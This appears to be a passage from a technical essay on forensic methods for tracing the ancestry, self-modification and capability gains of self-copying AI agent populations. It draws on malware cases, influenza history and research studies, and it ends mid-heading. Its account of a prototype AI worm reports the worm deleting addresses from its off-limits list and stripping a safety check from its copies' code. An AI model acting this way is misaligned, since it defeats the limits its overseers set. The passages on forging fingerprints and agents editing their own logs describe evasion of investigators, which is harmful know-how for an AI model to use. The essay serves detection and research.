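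Analysts should treat a missing part as unknown, not as different. If they counted agent E's missing model weights as a similarity of 0, E would look less related to every other agent only because nobody had found its weights. The record should also distinguish a part that never existed from one that somebody deleted or failed to recover, because an agent built without memory works differently from one whose memory is missing.

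Each match needs its own confidence level and a stated reason for it. If someone later finds a public copy of prompt 2, investigators can then lower their confidence in the link between D and E without reconsidering the link between C and E.

### False gaps and false bursts

Investigators see only the agents that somebody has found, and the chance of finding one changes over time. Suppose 1,000 new agents join a population every month. Investigators find 1% of them in August and 10% in September, after someone publishes a fingerprint to search for. Sightings rise from 10 to 100, although the number of new agents hasn't changed. If the main search service then goes offline in October, the population will seem to have disappeared.

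Gaps between sightings can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a scaffold gains ten lines every month from January to October, but investigators see it only in January, February, September and October. They find ten new lines in February, 70 in September and ten in October. If they date each change by the sighting in which it first appears, they may conclude that development sped up in September.

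Investigators can partly correct for this by recording how much they searched for each set of sightings, including searches that found nothing. If they found 10 agents after scanning 5,000 servers in August and 100 after scanning 50,000 in September, the rate was 0.2% in both months. The rates are comparable only if the two sets of servers were similar, which they would not be if the September scan concentrated on servers already under suspicion.

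Investigators should also count versions separately from sightings. In the Sytro malware family, most samples were disguised copies of a few versions, so the number of samples was almost useless for estimating how often its developers had changed the program.

Collecting only the agents that are still running introduces another bias. Branching appears to speed up toward the present, because the sample is missing branches that died long ago but still includes recent ones that will soon die. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024), a study of simulated evolution, notes that saving "fossil" genomes during a run lets extinct lineages appear in the tree. For agents, old backups and disk images from abandoned servers could serve as fossils.

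### Most matches can be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false links if very few of the pairs are related. Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs and detects 90% of related ones, which is close to what Stemma achieved on models. Investigators apply it to 10,000 unrelated pairs and 20 related ones:

- False links: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- True links found: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- Share of reported links that are true: 18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

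This problem can arise even in a modest collection. A collection of n sightings contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 142 sightings make 10,011 pairs. Doubling the number of sightings roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only about doubles the number of parent-child pairs to find. With the same test, a larger collection therefore tends to have a higher proportion of false links.

False links do further damage when analysts use links to group sightings. Placing 100 false links at random among 142 sightings would typically connect about half of the sightings into one supposed family. The implausible cluster of 61,651 agent skills may have formed partly this way.

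For 90% of the reported links to be true, the test could produce only two false links, a false-match rate of 0.02%. Checking the 118 matches with a second test is usually easier than achieving that rate. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 16 true links and one false link remain, so 94% of the remaining links are true.

But the mistakes are often not independent. Suppose 50 of the 100 false links come from a public framework that causes the same error in both tests. All 50 pass the second test, and only about 24% of the remaining links are true. Comparing the same scaffolds with another text-matching tool would therefore help less than removing the framework or checking a different part of the agents.

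### Planted evidence in Olympic Destroyer

These calculations cover accidental matches, but a match can also be deliberate. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It reportedly interrupted journalists' WiFi and took the official website offline, so people could not print their tickets.

Researchers soon found features in the malware that pointed to hackers allegedly connected with China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Talos, the threat research group at Cisco, reviewed the main clues:

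| Suspect | What Olympic Destroyer had in common | Problem with the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | A similar file name, and a routine that wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Both were publicly documented |
| APT3 | 18.5% of its code, shared with a password-stealing tool | The tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| APT10 | A function for generating encryption keys | None given, although other clues pointed elsewhere |
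| The authors of NotPetya | Code derived from Mimikatz, and similar ways of spreading | Mimikatz is public, and the spreading relied on legitimate Windows functions |

The malware also loaded data structures from a public demonstration of EternalBlue, an exploit that NotPetya had used, but never did anything with them. Talos thought the author had probably added them to mislead analysts, but they could also have been left over from an abandoned feature.

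The strongest clue was in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's linker writes when it assembles a program. The header lists the development tools used and how many pieces of the program each one produced. Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component had the same header as malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. SecurityWeek reports that no other files in the database of Kaspersky, a security company, had this header, which made the match nearly conclusive if judged by rarity alone.

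The Rich header was also forged. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6. But the wiper referred to mscoree.dll, which did not exist when that version was current, and its startup code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built nearly the same program with Visual Studio 2010, they got a completely different header. A program needs its startup code to run but does not need an accurate Rich header, so the startup code was much better evidence of how someone had built the wiper.

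Another sample supported this conclusion. Someone in France uploaded it to a scanning service on 9 February, a few hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. The service recorded the upload time, whereas attackers can fake the compilation time inside a file. This version of the wiper no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting the computer down, and its Rich header looked genuine. Kaspersky's researchers suspected that the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake header.

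Evidence from outside the software also mattered. Kaspersky said in its announcement that its researchers had preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, based on the header and similar tactics. They rechecked the header after finding inconsistencies in the attackers' motives and methods at a compromised site in South Korea. The Securelist account suggests less confusion, describing the match as "too good to be true" from the start. Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence for Lazarus, but it did not show who the attackers were.

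The possibility of planting limits how much any fingerprint can prove. If connected programs always share the fingerprint, then:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (chance of an accidental match + chance that someone planted it)

If one unrelated program in a million would match by accident, the likelihood ratio is a million. But if 2% of unrelated attackers would plant the fingerprint, the ratio falls to about 50, however rare accidental matches are. Nobody knows the chance of planting, but it presumably rises once investigators publish a fingerprint, because attackers then know what to copy.

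The misspelt variable name that connects A to C would be easy to plant. A close match between privately fine-tuned weights is harder to fake, because the forger would have to obtain the weights. Investigators can also compare an agent's labels with the parts it needs to run. If a settings file names one model but the scaffold formats every message for another, somebody may have edited the settings to mislead investigators.

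### Markers that record ancestry

Researchers who simulate evolution can avoid much of this inference by building a record of ancestry into their digital organisms, which are simple programs or pieces of data that reproduce with random changes. A central log of every birth would give a perfect family tree, but when a simulation runs on thousands of processors, the log becomes a bottleneck and losing a little data can disconnect large parts of the tree.

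Moreno, Dolson and Ofria (2022), in *Hereditary Stratigraphy*, proposed storing the record in the organisms instead. The name comes from the study of rock layers. At birth, an organism inherits its parent's list of markers and adds a new random one. For example, two organisms might have these markers for generations 0 to 4:

- **First organism:** 71, 208, 15, 94, 33
- **Second organism:** 71, 208, 15, 160, 33

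The lists agree up to generation 2 and differ at generation 3, so the two lineages had separated by then. The matching 33 at the end is a coincidence. A mismatch shows that the lineages had separated, as long as the markers copy correctly, but a match may be accidental. The chance of an accidental match is 1 in 256 for a one-byte marker and 1 in 2 for a one-bit marker. With one-bit markers, the chance of five accidental matches in a row is 1 in 32, so an analyst who wants 95% confidence has to disregard the last five matches before the difference.

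The list would eventually become too long, so each organism deletes old markers according to a fixed rule. The rule that worked best keeps more recent markers than old ones, which makes the error proportional to the time since the split. At 10% error, the method can date a split 1,000 generations ago to within about 100 generations, and one ten generations ago to within one. Storage grows slowly because each doubling of the number of generations adds roughly the same number of markers. Moreno and colleagues calculate that less than a kilobyte is enough to date a split to within 10%, with 95% confidence, after a trillion generations.

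Greater precision needs more markers. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) gives the numbers for its own simulations:

| Resolution | Markers kept by each organism |
|---|---|
| 33% | 68 |
| 10% | 170 |
| 3% | 435 |
| 1% | 1,239 |

Moreno and colleagues also tested whether the markers could recover known family trees from simulated populations of 100 to 165 organisms. With 64 bits per organism, they recovered between 47.75% and 85.70% of the information in the original trees, though the paper's abstract gives only the higher figure. With 4,096 bits, the range was 51.13% to 83.53%, so extra storage raised the lowest result only slightly. Many small markers usually worked better than a few large ones, probably because they covered more generations. One-bit markers did better than 64-bit markers in 20 comparisons, worse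 in three, and about the same in seven.

The method now works on very large populations. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reconstructed two trees of a billion genomes in 2.6 and 2.9 hours, using 64 one-bit markers per genome. Their program reads each list of markers as a string of characters and sends two organisms down the same path until their strings differ. When an organism has deleted a marker, the program must allow for any value at that position. The older algorithm searched all the possible paths again for every organism. The new one builds shortcuts past deleted markers and was about 300 times as fast on trees of 10,000 organisms. The paper tests speed, and the new algorithm should produce the same trees as the older one, so they should be no more accurate.

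For AI agents, somebody would have to add the markers before the lineages separated. Adding a marker to both A and C after their discovery would help investigators follow their later descendants, but it could not show how A and C were related. Every copy would also have to keep the old markers and add a new one. A simulator can enforce this, but outside a simulator an operator or an agent can delete the list, stop updating it, or paste in another agent's list, as Olympic Destroyer's developers did when they copied the Rich header.

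Partial deletion would also cause trouble. The algorithm used by Singhvi and colleagues assumes that every organism deletes markers by the same rule, so that a marker missing from one organism is also missing from all those the program adds later. An operator who deleted entries at random would break that assumption.

The original method also assumes that every organism has one parent, but E would not fit this assumption. Moreno and colleagues suggest a future extension that tracks parts of a genome separately. An agent would similarly need separate lists for its weights, prompt and scaffold. The developer of a commercial agent could add these lists and check them on its own servers, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not make people who download it keep them.

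Without deliberate markers, files that agents happen to extend over time can partly take their place. Two agents' memory notes that match up to a certain date work like two lists of markers. A scaffold's version-control history could be even more informative, since each saved change normally includes a hash identifying the previous one.

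## Whether agents or people made the changes

An ancestry network can show that agent C's scaffold came from A's version, but not who changed the fifty lines. The files would look the same whether a person or the March agent made the changes. Investigators need other evidence to tell which did, such as when the changes appeared, whether half-finished versions exist, and who had access to the machine at the time.

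### Four explanations for a new variant

As with the June agent, an unfamiliar variant may come from a person's re-release, an upstream release of a model or framework, or self-modification. It may also be an unchanged copy whose differences are superficial, like a repacked malware sample. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Weights | Prompt | Scaffold | Intermediate versions | Timing |
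|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copying | Same as parent | Same | Same, apart from local settings | None | New sightings follow the spread to new machines |
| Human re-release or editing | Same, or whatever model the person chose | Matches an old version, or has edits | Matches an old version, or has edits | Few on the agents' machines, because drafts stay on the person's computer | Long gaps, then several changes at once |
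| Upstream release | Match a newly published model, if the model is what changed | Usually the same | Public parts match a new release, private parts stay the same | In the outside developer's release history | Never before the release date, and unrelated agents change at about the same time |
| Self-modification | Usually the same, unless the agent retrains or replaces its model | May have edits | May have edits | Many small steps and failed attempts on the agents' own machines | Changes come while agents are running, often soon after a failure |

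These predictions follow from how agents work. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tested them on a population with a known history.

An upstream release is the easiest explanation to check, because published models and frameworks have release dates. Another check is to compare C with unrelated agents. If those agents also gained the same fifty lines in June, the lines probably came from a framework they all use.

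Self-modification is harder to confirm. Failed edits, test scripts and backup copies on an agent's own machine would support it, but an agent might delete them or rewrite the whole file in one step. A sudden large change between two sightings is poor evidence that a person made it, because investigators may have missed the versions in between.

Changes to different parts of one agent may need different explanations. C's new model is an upstream release, but either a person or an agent could have written the fifty changed lines in its scaffold.

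### When a person uses a coding tool

Human editing and self-modification should look most alike when a person uses an AI coding tool to write the next version. The person describes a problem, and the tool changes a few lines, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. This may continue overnight while the person is asleep. It leaves code in a model's style, many small changes and traces of failed attempts, as self-modification would.

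Suppose code in a model's style appears in 90% of self-modified scaffolds, 90% of scaffolds that people edit with a coding tool, and 10% of scaffolds that people edit by hand. If nobody used coding tools, finding such code would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favor of self-modification. If 80% of people used them, the code would appear in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the scaffolds that people edited, and the ratio would fall to 0.9/0.74, or about 1.2, which would make the code almost worthless as evidence of self-modification.

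The location of the drafts is more informative. A coding tool normally runs on its user's computer, so only the finished version reaches the agents' machines, whereas an agent that edits itself leaves its drafts where it runs. But if an operator logs in to the agent's server and uses the coding tool there, the main remaining difference is the instruction that started the edit.

There are also cases between the two extremes, so investigators should record separately who asked for a change, who wrote it and who put it into use:

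| Case | Who asked for the change | Who wrote it | Who put it into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits by hand | Person | Person | Person |
| A person uses a coding tool | Person | Coding tool | Person |
| An operator tells the agent to improve itself | Person | Agent | Agent |
| An agent installs a newly published model | Agent | Outside developer | Agent |
| An agent edits itself unprompted | Agent | Agent | Agent |

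The last three cases all involve self-modification, but an agent that only edits itself on request would stop changing if its operator disappeared. If the operator had left a standing instruction, like the one telling PROMPTFLUX to have itself rewritten every hour, the agent could keep changing.

### Variants of Mirai

The Mirai botnet shows that a population can spread automatically while people write the new versions. Mirai infected routers, cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that it reached 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016, without anyone choosing each target. The program changed much more slowly. Between 7 August and 30 September, people uploaded 24 different Mirai files to VirusTotal. Later files had code for shutting down rival malware and a longer list of passwords to try.

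Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), Mirai's author hoped others would use it to create their own botnets, which would help hide his.

Many people made changes to the Mirai malware. Between November 2016 and February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 new lists of usernames and passwords in Mirai files. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) describes how analysts can use these lists and other settings to sort the variants. Antonakakis and colleagues also drew a family tree of the lists and traced all the divergent ones back to the list in the published code.

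That tree alone would not show that people were responsible, because a single program that kept modifying itself could branch in the same way. The control servers are better evidence, because they fell into 33 clusters with no shared infrastructure and some of the botnets attacked each other. Of the 484 control-server addresses that issued attack commands, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks. These findings and the burst of variants after a known release date make competing human operators by far the best explanation.

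The number of operators is less clear, because Antonakakis and colleagues could not link each cluster to a different operator. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Fortinet attributed four later botnets (Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni) to a single author. Cozzi and colleagues identified 386 possible Mirai variants but could match only 57 to source code they had collected online. Some of the malware packages they collected, from several families, included changelogs, in which developers list their changes. A changelog is more direct evidence of human editing than any similarity score, although anyone can write a false one.

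Growth was a poor guide to whether a botnet was changing. The Mirai cluster with the most traffic showed no trend of changes in its files, while a cluster that quickly added several new passwords ranked only 19th of 33.

If someone publishes an agent's scaffold, investigators should expect a similar burst of variants. From that date, shared code is much weaker evidence of a shared operator. It is harder to interpret the variants if the scaffold's author sells or leaks it privately, because investigators would see them without knowing about the release and might conclude that the agents had begun to change themselves.

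### The influenza strain that returned in 1977

People can also bring back an old version. H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans during the 1957 pandemic. *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* reports that the virus reappeared in China in May 1977 and in Russia that November, and mainly affected people born after 1957, who had no immunity to it.

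The genes of the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses accumulate mutations as they replicate, so a virus that had been circulating unnoticed for 27 years should have had quite different genes. *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* concludes that the virus had not replicated and evolved in the meantime and had probably been in a laboratory freezer.

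There is less agreement about how the virus got out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory work. Many but not all of the isolates were sensitive to temperature, a sign of research on live vaccines. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial most likely. It also reports that the few genetic differences put the release about a year before anyone detected the virus.

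*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that World Health Organization experts, meeting in April 1976, urged extreme caution over live H1N1 vaccines after hearing that several researchers planned to make them. The warning is further evidence because it shows that scientists were considering such work around the time the 1950 strain came back, but it was about strains from New Jersey, not the 1950 strain.

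*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* is more cautious about the explanation. It rejects the idea that the virus lay dormant in nature, because dormancy does not fit the biology of influenza, but says that nobody has confirmed the frozen-sample theories. The genetic match is strong evidence that people preserved the virus, but much weaker evidence about what they were doing when it escaped. Similarly, an old agent could return because a criminal relaunched it or because an administrator restored an infected server from a backup.

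The reasoning about mutations does not apply to agents, though. Digital copying is normally exact, so an agent identical to one seen nine months earlier could have been running and copying itself the whole time. To tell whether it was in storage instead, investigators need a part that changes with use, such as memory notes. If the dated notes stop in March and resume in December, the agent was probably switched off in between.

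### A worm that adapts to each target

Variation in what agents do may not be heritable. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the prototype virus that Clark called self-sustaining. In 15 experiments, they released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with planted weaknesses and let it run for seven days. It copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and the longest chains reached seven generations.

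The worm used a language model to generate an approach for each machine it encountered, so two copies could behave very differently. But the researchers did not fine-tune the model or instruct the worm to improve its own code. An observer who treated each new approach as a new version would have counted many versions of what was mostly the same program.

Investigators could check whether a difference in behavior is heritable by running two recovered copies on the same isolated test machines. They would repeat each run several times because a model's choices are partly random. Suppose one copy used method X on its machine and another used method Y on a different one. If both use X on the first machine and Y on the second, they are responding to the machine. If each copy keeps its own method on both machines, the difference is probably heritable.

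New information can also change behavior without creating a new version. The worm exploited several software flaws that became public after its model's training ended, because the researchers had supplied published information about them. An outside observer might have taken this for self-improvement.

Memory can make a change last longer. In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The agents found and shared the passwords, and the worm spread much faster. The researchers then tried to stop all the agents but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave. The change was heritable without any edit to the program, but it began with a human mistake.

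The worm also sometimes edited its own code. It removed addresses from its list of off-limits machines. When a faulty safety check prevented a new copy from starting, the parent sometimes deleted the check from the copy's code and tried again. If the edited copy then copied its own files, its descendants would also have lacked the check, but the account of these incidents does not follow the change into later generations. The containment outside the worm's machines held throughout.

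An investigator who had recovered only the files would probably have blamed a person for the missing check. Guan and colleagues point out that a malicious person could remove it from the source code, and doing so would be an obvious step for anyone who stole the worm. The researchers knew that the worm had removed the check because they were recording its actions.

### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

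Even without an agent's files, investigators can check the timing of its activity for signs of human involvement. Li (2026) tried this in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity, and Li wanted to know how much of this people had prompted. Li studied who caused the posts rather than who edited the agents, but the problem is similar.

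The agents used a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a schedule, at least four hours apart, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can tell it to post at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

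Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours average 4 hours with a standard deviation of 0.71 hours, so their coefficient of variation is 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is 1.44. Li treated agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, leaving 29.9% in between.

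To check the labels, Li used a shutdown that followed a security breach. When the site came back, it had reset every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li gives the overall figure as 36.9%. Li concludes that the agents people were actively using returned first, and that the labels therefore measure something real.

This validation is weak. Every agent needed a person to log it in again, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention but not that the owner was prompting the posts. Li also reports 54.8% for the full sample, which conflicts with the 36.9% figure and would make the contrast smaller. Elsewhere, Li reverses the order of return, claiming that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Li calls it 44 hours but the start and end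 times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart.

The shutdown may also account for some of the irregular timing among the agents that came back, by making regular agents look irregular. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but not the gap that the shutdown caused. An agent that posted 11 times at four-hour intervals, went silent for 44 hours, and then posted again would have a coefficient of about 1.5, so Li's method would label it human-influenced.

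Li acknowledges that the real origin of every post was unknown. Two other possible signs of human influence, the content of the posts and the type of account that owned the agent, had almost no association with posting rhythm (0.04 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li interprets this to mean that the three signals measure different aspects of human involvement, but the result is just as consistent with posting rhythm being a poor measure of human involvement.

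Regular timing shows only that software is triggering the posts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to scripts under one person's control. Similarly, if an agent's scaffold changed every night at midnight, the schedule would not show who had set it.

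The best-known finding is that no clearly autonomous agent started any of six viral topics, but the method could classify the originators of only four. If 15.3% of agents were autonomous and the originators were a random selection, there would be about a half chance that none of those four was autonomous (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

Li's general conclusion may still be right. Li cites a security company's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and a news investigation that found people could post as any agent. Li finished the paper in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI coding tools, and warns that errors may remain.

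Agents can also be very active without changing much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found only modest drift in what individual Moltbook agents wrote, and no meaningful adaptation from taking part. Investigators who see agents exchanging thousands of messages should not assume that the agents are modifying one another.

### Combining the clues

Investigators can combine several weak clues by multiplying odds. Suppose they begin with odds of 1:4, or a 20% chance, that the March agent edited its own scaffold to produce C. They then find two clues:

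- A memory note from the March agent describes the error that the fifty lines fix. This is three times as likely if the agent made the edit.
- A comment in the new code describes the same error. This is twice as likely if the agent made the edit.

If the clues are independent, the odds become:

1/4 × 3 × 2 = 6/4

Odds of 6:4 are a probability of 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

But the comment might just repeat the note. Suppose that whoever edited the code, person or agent, would have read the note and copied its description into the comment. The comment then adds no evidence once investigators have the note, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds become 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or a probability of 43%. The same two clues now make self-modification less likely than not, when before they made it more likely than not. For many real pairs of clues, the right answer would lie between this probability and the earlier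 one.

The starting odds matter even more. Nobody has confirmed that a self-sustaining, self-modifying population exists outside a laboratory, so 1:4 may be too high. With starting odds of 1:99, two independent clues with the same ratios would raise the probability from 1% to only about 6%.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which alternatives investigators consider. The memory note might be good evidence against the hypothesis that a person edited the code by hand without looking at the agent's files, but it would be little or no evidence against the hypothesis that an operator read the note and asked a coding tool to fix the error.

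### Why a record of the edit is better evidence

If a person and an agent would have produced the same fifty lines, the lines have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they are not evidence for either one. The same is true of any tree that investigators build from the lines, because it contains no information that was not in the files. More samples or a better algorithm could improve the tree, but it still would not help identify who edited the code.

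A log of the edit can distinguish self-modification from a human change because it records the event itself. Suppose the server's log shows that the agent's process saved the new file at 02:14 and that nobody had logged in for nine days. Suppose also that the agent's record of its model requests shows it had just hit an error, and contains no instruction from a person to fix it. If self-modification would always leave records like these, and 2% of human edits would misleadingly do so too, the likelihood ratio is 50. With prior odds of 1:4, the records would raise the probability of self-modification from 20% to about 93%.

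The 2% figure depends on who could have altered the records. Guan and colleagues stored the first worm's code where the worm could not change it, but later copies could edit their own code, including the part that reported their actions. The researchers therefore also inspected every machine from outside and counted a copy only when the inspection and the worm's logs agreed.

Version-control histories have a similar weakness. They can show the order of the edits, but a person or an agent can set the author's name on each one to any text. Records that a cloud company or model provider keeps on its own servers are more trustworthy, because neither the agent nor its operator can easily change them. A provider's records could also include the prompt that led to an edit, which may be the only way to tell whether an agent edited itself unprompted or on request.

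Such records are least likely to exist for the populations that would cause the most concern. An agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines sends no requests to a model provider, and it may control the logs on those machines.

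## Whether the changes made the population more capable

Even if the logs show that the March agent wrote the fifty new lines itself, the lines may have done nothing useful. To find out whether a population is improving, investigators have to distinguish change, spread and improvement. A change is any difference between two versions. It spreads if a growing share of agents have it. It is an improvement if agents with it do better than agents without it on the same tasks under the same conditions.

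A shorter scaffold might spread because it copies faster, even if it solves fewer tasks, and a better one might disappear because the police seized the only server running it.

### Running old and new versions on the same tasks

The most direct way to measure improvement is to run the recovered versions on a fixed set of tasks. Each version would run on a fresh machine with no internet connection and the same time and token limits. The tasks can be harmless, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, as long as they need skills similar to those the agents use. Investigators should write the tasks after recovering the agents, because a newer model may have seen older tasks during training.

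Investigators need to decide separately whether agents keep their notes during testing, because notes that contain the answer to a task will raise an agent's score without making it any better at other tasks. They could run each version with its notes and again without them. An agent that normally looks things up online will also do worse in isolation than it would outside.

The budget matters because a scaffold can raise an agent's score just by making more attempts. Suppose an agent has an independent 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt. A new scaffold that makes three attempts and always recognizes a correct answer would solve 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of tasks, using about three times as many tokens. The agent is now more useful to an operator who can afford the extra tokens, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed, so investigators should report the cost next to the score.

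### Swapping one part at a time

The June agent differs from the March agent in both its model and its scaffold. Testing the two complete agents would not show which part made the difference, so investigators should also test the two mixed combinations:

| | March scaffold | June scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **March model** | 20% | 26% |
| **June model** | 35% | 44% |

With these invented scores, the total gain is 44 − 20 = 24 points. The new model alone adds 35 − 20 = 15 points, and the new scaffold alone adds 26 − 20 = 6. The remaining 3 points are an interaction, meaning the new scaffold helps the new model more than it helped the old one.

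If the June model was an upstream release, an outside developer produced 15 of the 24 points, so most of the gain was not self-improvement. The March agent's own work accounts for 6 points if it wrote every new line of the scaffold, or 9 if investigators also credit it with the whole interaction. If an operator wrote those lines, none of the gain was self-improvement.

Measuring differences this small takes many tasks. With 100 separate tasks for each combination, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 6 points for the scaffold's effect and 9 for the interaction. The 6-point effect could easily be luck, and the 3-point interaction would be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 1.5 points would take about 3,700 tasks per combination. Giving all four combinations the same tasks should help, because differences in task difficulty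 would then mostly cancel out.

Some swaps may be impossible because the old scaffold formats its messages in a way the new model can't read, or because a developer has withdrawn the old model. Investigators can then compare the scaffolds by running both with a third model, but the effect of the original models remains unknown. Each extra part also doubles the number of combinations, so testing old and new versions of the model, scaffold, prompt and memory would require 16 combinations.

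### Whether variants last longer than chance predicts

Investigators who can't run the agents may still have a record of which variants were present and when. They can use it to ask whether some variants lasted longer than luck would explain. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised evolutionary activity statistics for this purpose while studying artificial life. Each variant has a counter that goes up by one for every period in which the variant is present. Three figures summarize the counters:

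- **Diversity** is the number of variants present.
- **Mean cumulative activity** is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity.
- **New activity** is the sum of only those counters that have recently passed a threshold, divided by the diversity.

Suppose four scaffold variants are present in October, with counters of 8, 5, 2 and 1 months. Diversity is 4 and mean cumulative activity is 16/4 = 4. If variants rarely last four months by luck, and investigators count those between four and six months as newly established, only the 5-month variant qualifies and new activity is 5/4 = 1.25.

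The threshold comes from a neutral model, a population in which no variant has an advantage. In a simulation, researchers can run a "shadow" that copies the real run except that chance decides which organisms reproduce. Nobody can rerun a population of agents on the internet, so investigators would need a more general model. Bedau proposes one and compares it with a simulation by Packard and with that simulation's shadow. The comparison supports using neutral models to measure adaptation, but it involves simulated organisms, and agents may copy themselves quite differently.

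A very simple neutral model shows how the test works. In each round, every agent leaves a random number of successors, averaging one, and then disappears. If s is the chance that a new variant with one copy survives a given number of rounds, the chance that it survives one more is:

next s = 1 − e^(−s)

Starting from s = 1, the chance of survival is 63% after one round, 27% after five and 16% after ten. So if 40 new variants appeared, about six should last ten rounds by luck alone. If 15 did, something other than luck was probably helping them, because the neutral model would produce a result that extreme less than once in 1,000 runs.

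Over long periods, the same statistics can distinguish populations with no adaptive activity, bounded activity, and activity that keeps growing. Researchers have applied this classification to a computer model of an ecosystem and to the fossil record. The last category is the most relevant to a population that might improve itself without end, but also the hardest to establish. When one simulation met the standard for it, researchers looked for weaknesses in the test and found two.

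The larger limitation for investigators is that a variant can persist without making agents more capable. It may last because it takes little compute to run, is hard to notice, or benefits from another part of the agent. If the fifty lines arrived together with a better model, they would spread with the model even if they were useless. Investigators could detect this with the swap test, but not by counting surviving variants.

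### How takedowns and operators imitate selection

A takedown can make one variant look fitter than another when neither is. Suppose that two scaffolds, X and Y, each have 500 copies, spread over two hosting companies:

| | Copies of X | Copies of Y | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Second company | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Both | 500 | 500 | 50% |

If the first company shuts down every agent on its servers, 50 copies of X and 450 copies of Y remain. Y's share of the population jumps from 50% to 90%, far more than a neutral model would predict. But Y's share at the second company was 90% both before and after the takedown, so its overall share rose only because of where the copies happened to be hosted.

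If investigators know about the takedown, they can correct for it by comparing variants within each hosting company, or by removing the same number of agents from the same places in the neutral model.

An operator can make a new version take over the population even if it is worse than the older ones. If someone launches 200 copies of the newest version every Monday and stops all the older ones, each new version will replace the last. The statistics would correctly show strong selection, but the operator would be doing the selecting. Investigators should count only the copies that agents made themselves. If they can't tell these from copies a person launched, the test can't show that the population is adapting on its own.

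### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented example of agents improving their own scaffolds is an experiment in which people openly built the selection process. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps an archive of coding agents and has them rewrite themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested the changes instead.

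The archive began with one simple agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration worked as follows:

1. The program chose a parent from the archive, favoring agents that had scored well and had few children.
2. The parent read the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to a copy of its own code, creating a new agent.
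4. The program tested the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent still worked and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its editing tool could view selected lines and replace exact pieces of text, while the original's could handle only whole files. The program also improved results by having the agent make several attempts and a second model choose the best. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025.

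The agents could edit their tools and workflow, but their weights stayed fixed. A family tree built from the weights would therefore have shown no change, even though the score more than doubled during the run.

A second run used Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Much of the difference probably comes from choosing the highest of many scores, which favors agents that were lucky on those 50 tasks. Investigators who pick the best of dozens of recovered versions will have the same problem, so they should retest that version on new tasks.

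#### A real swap test

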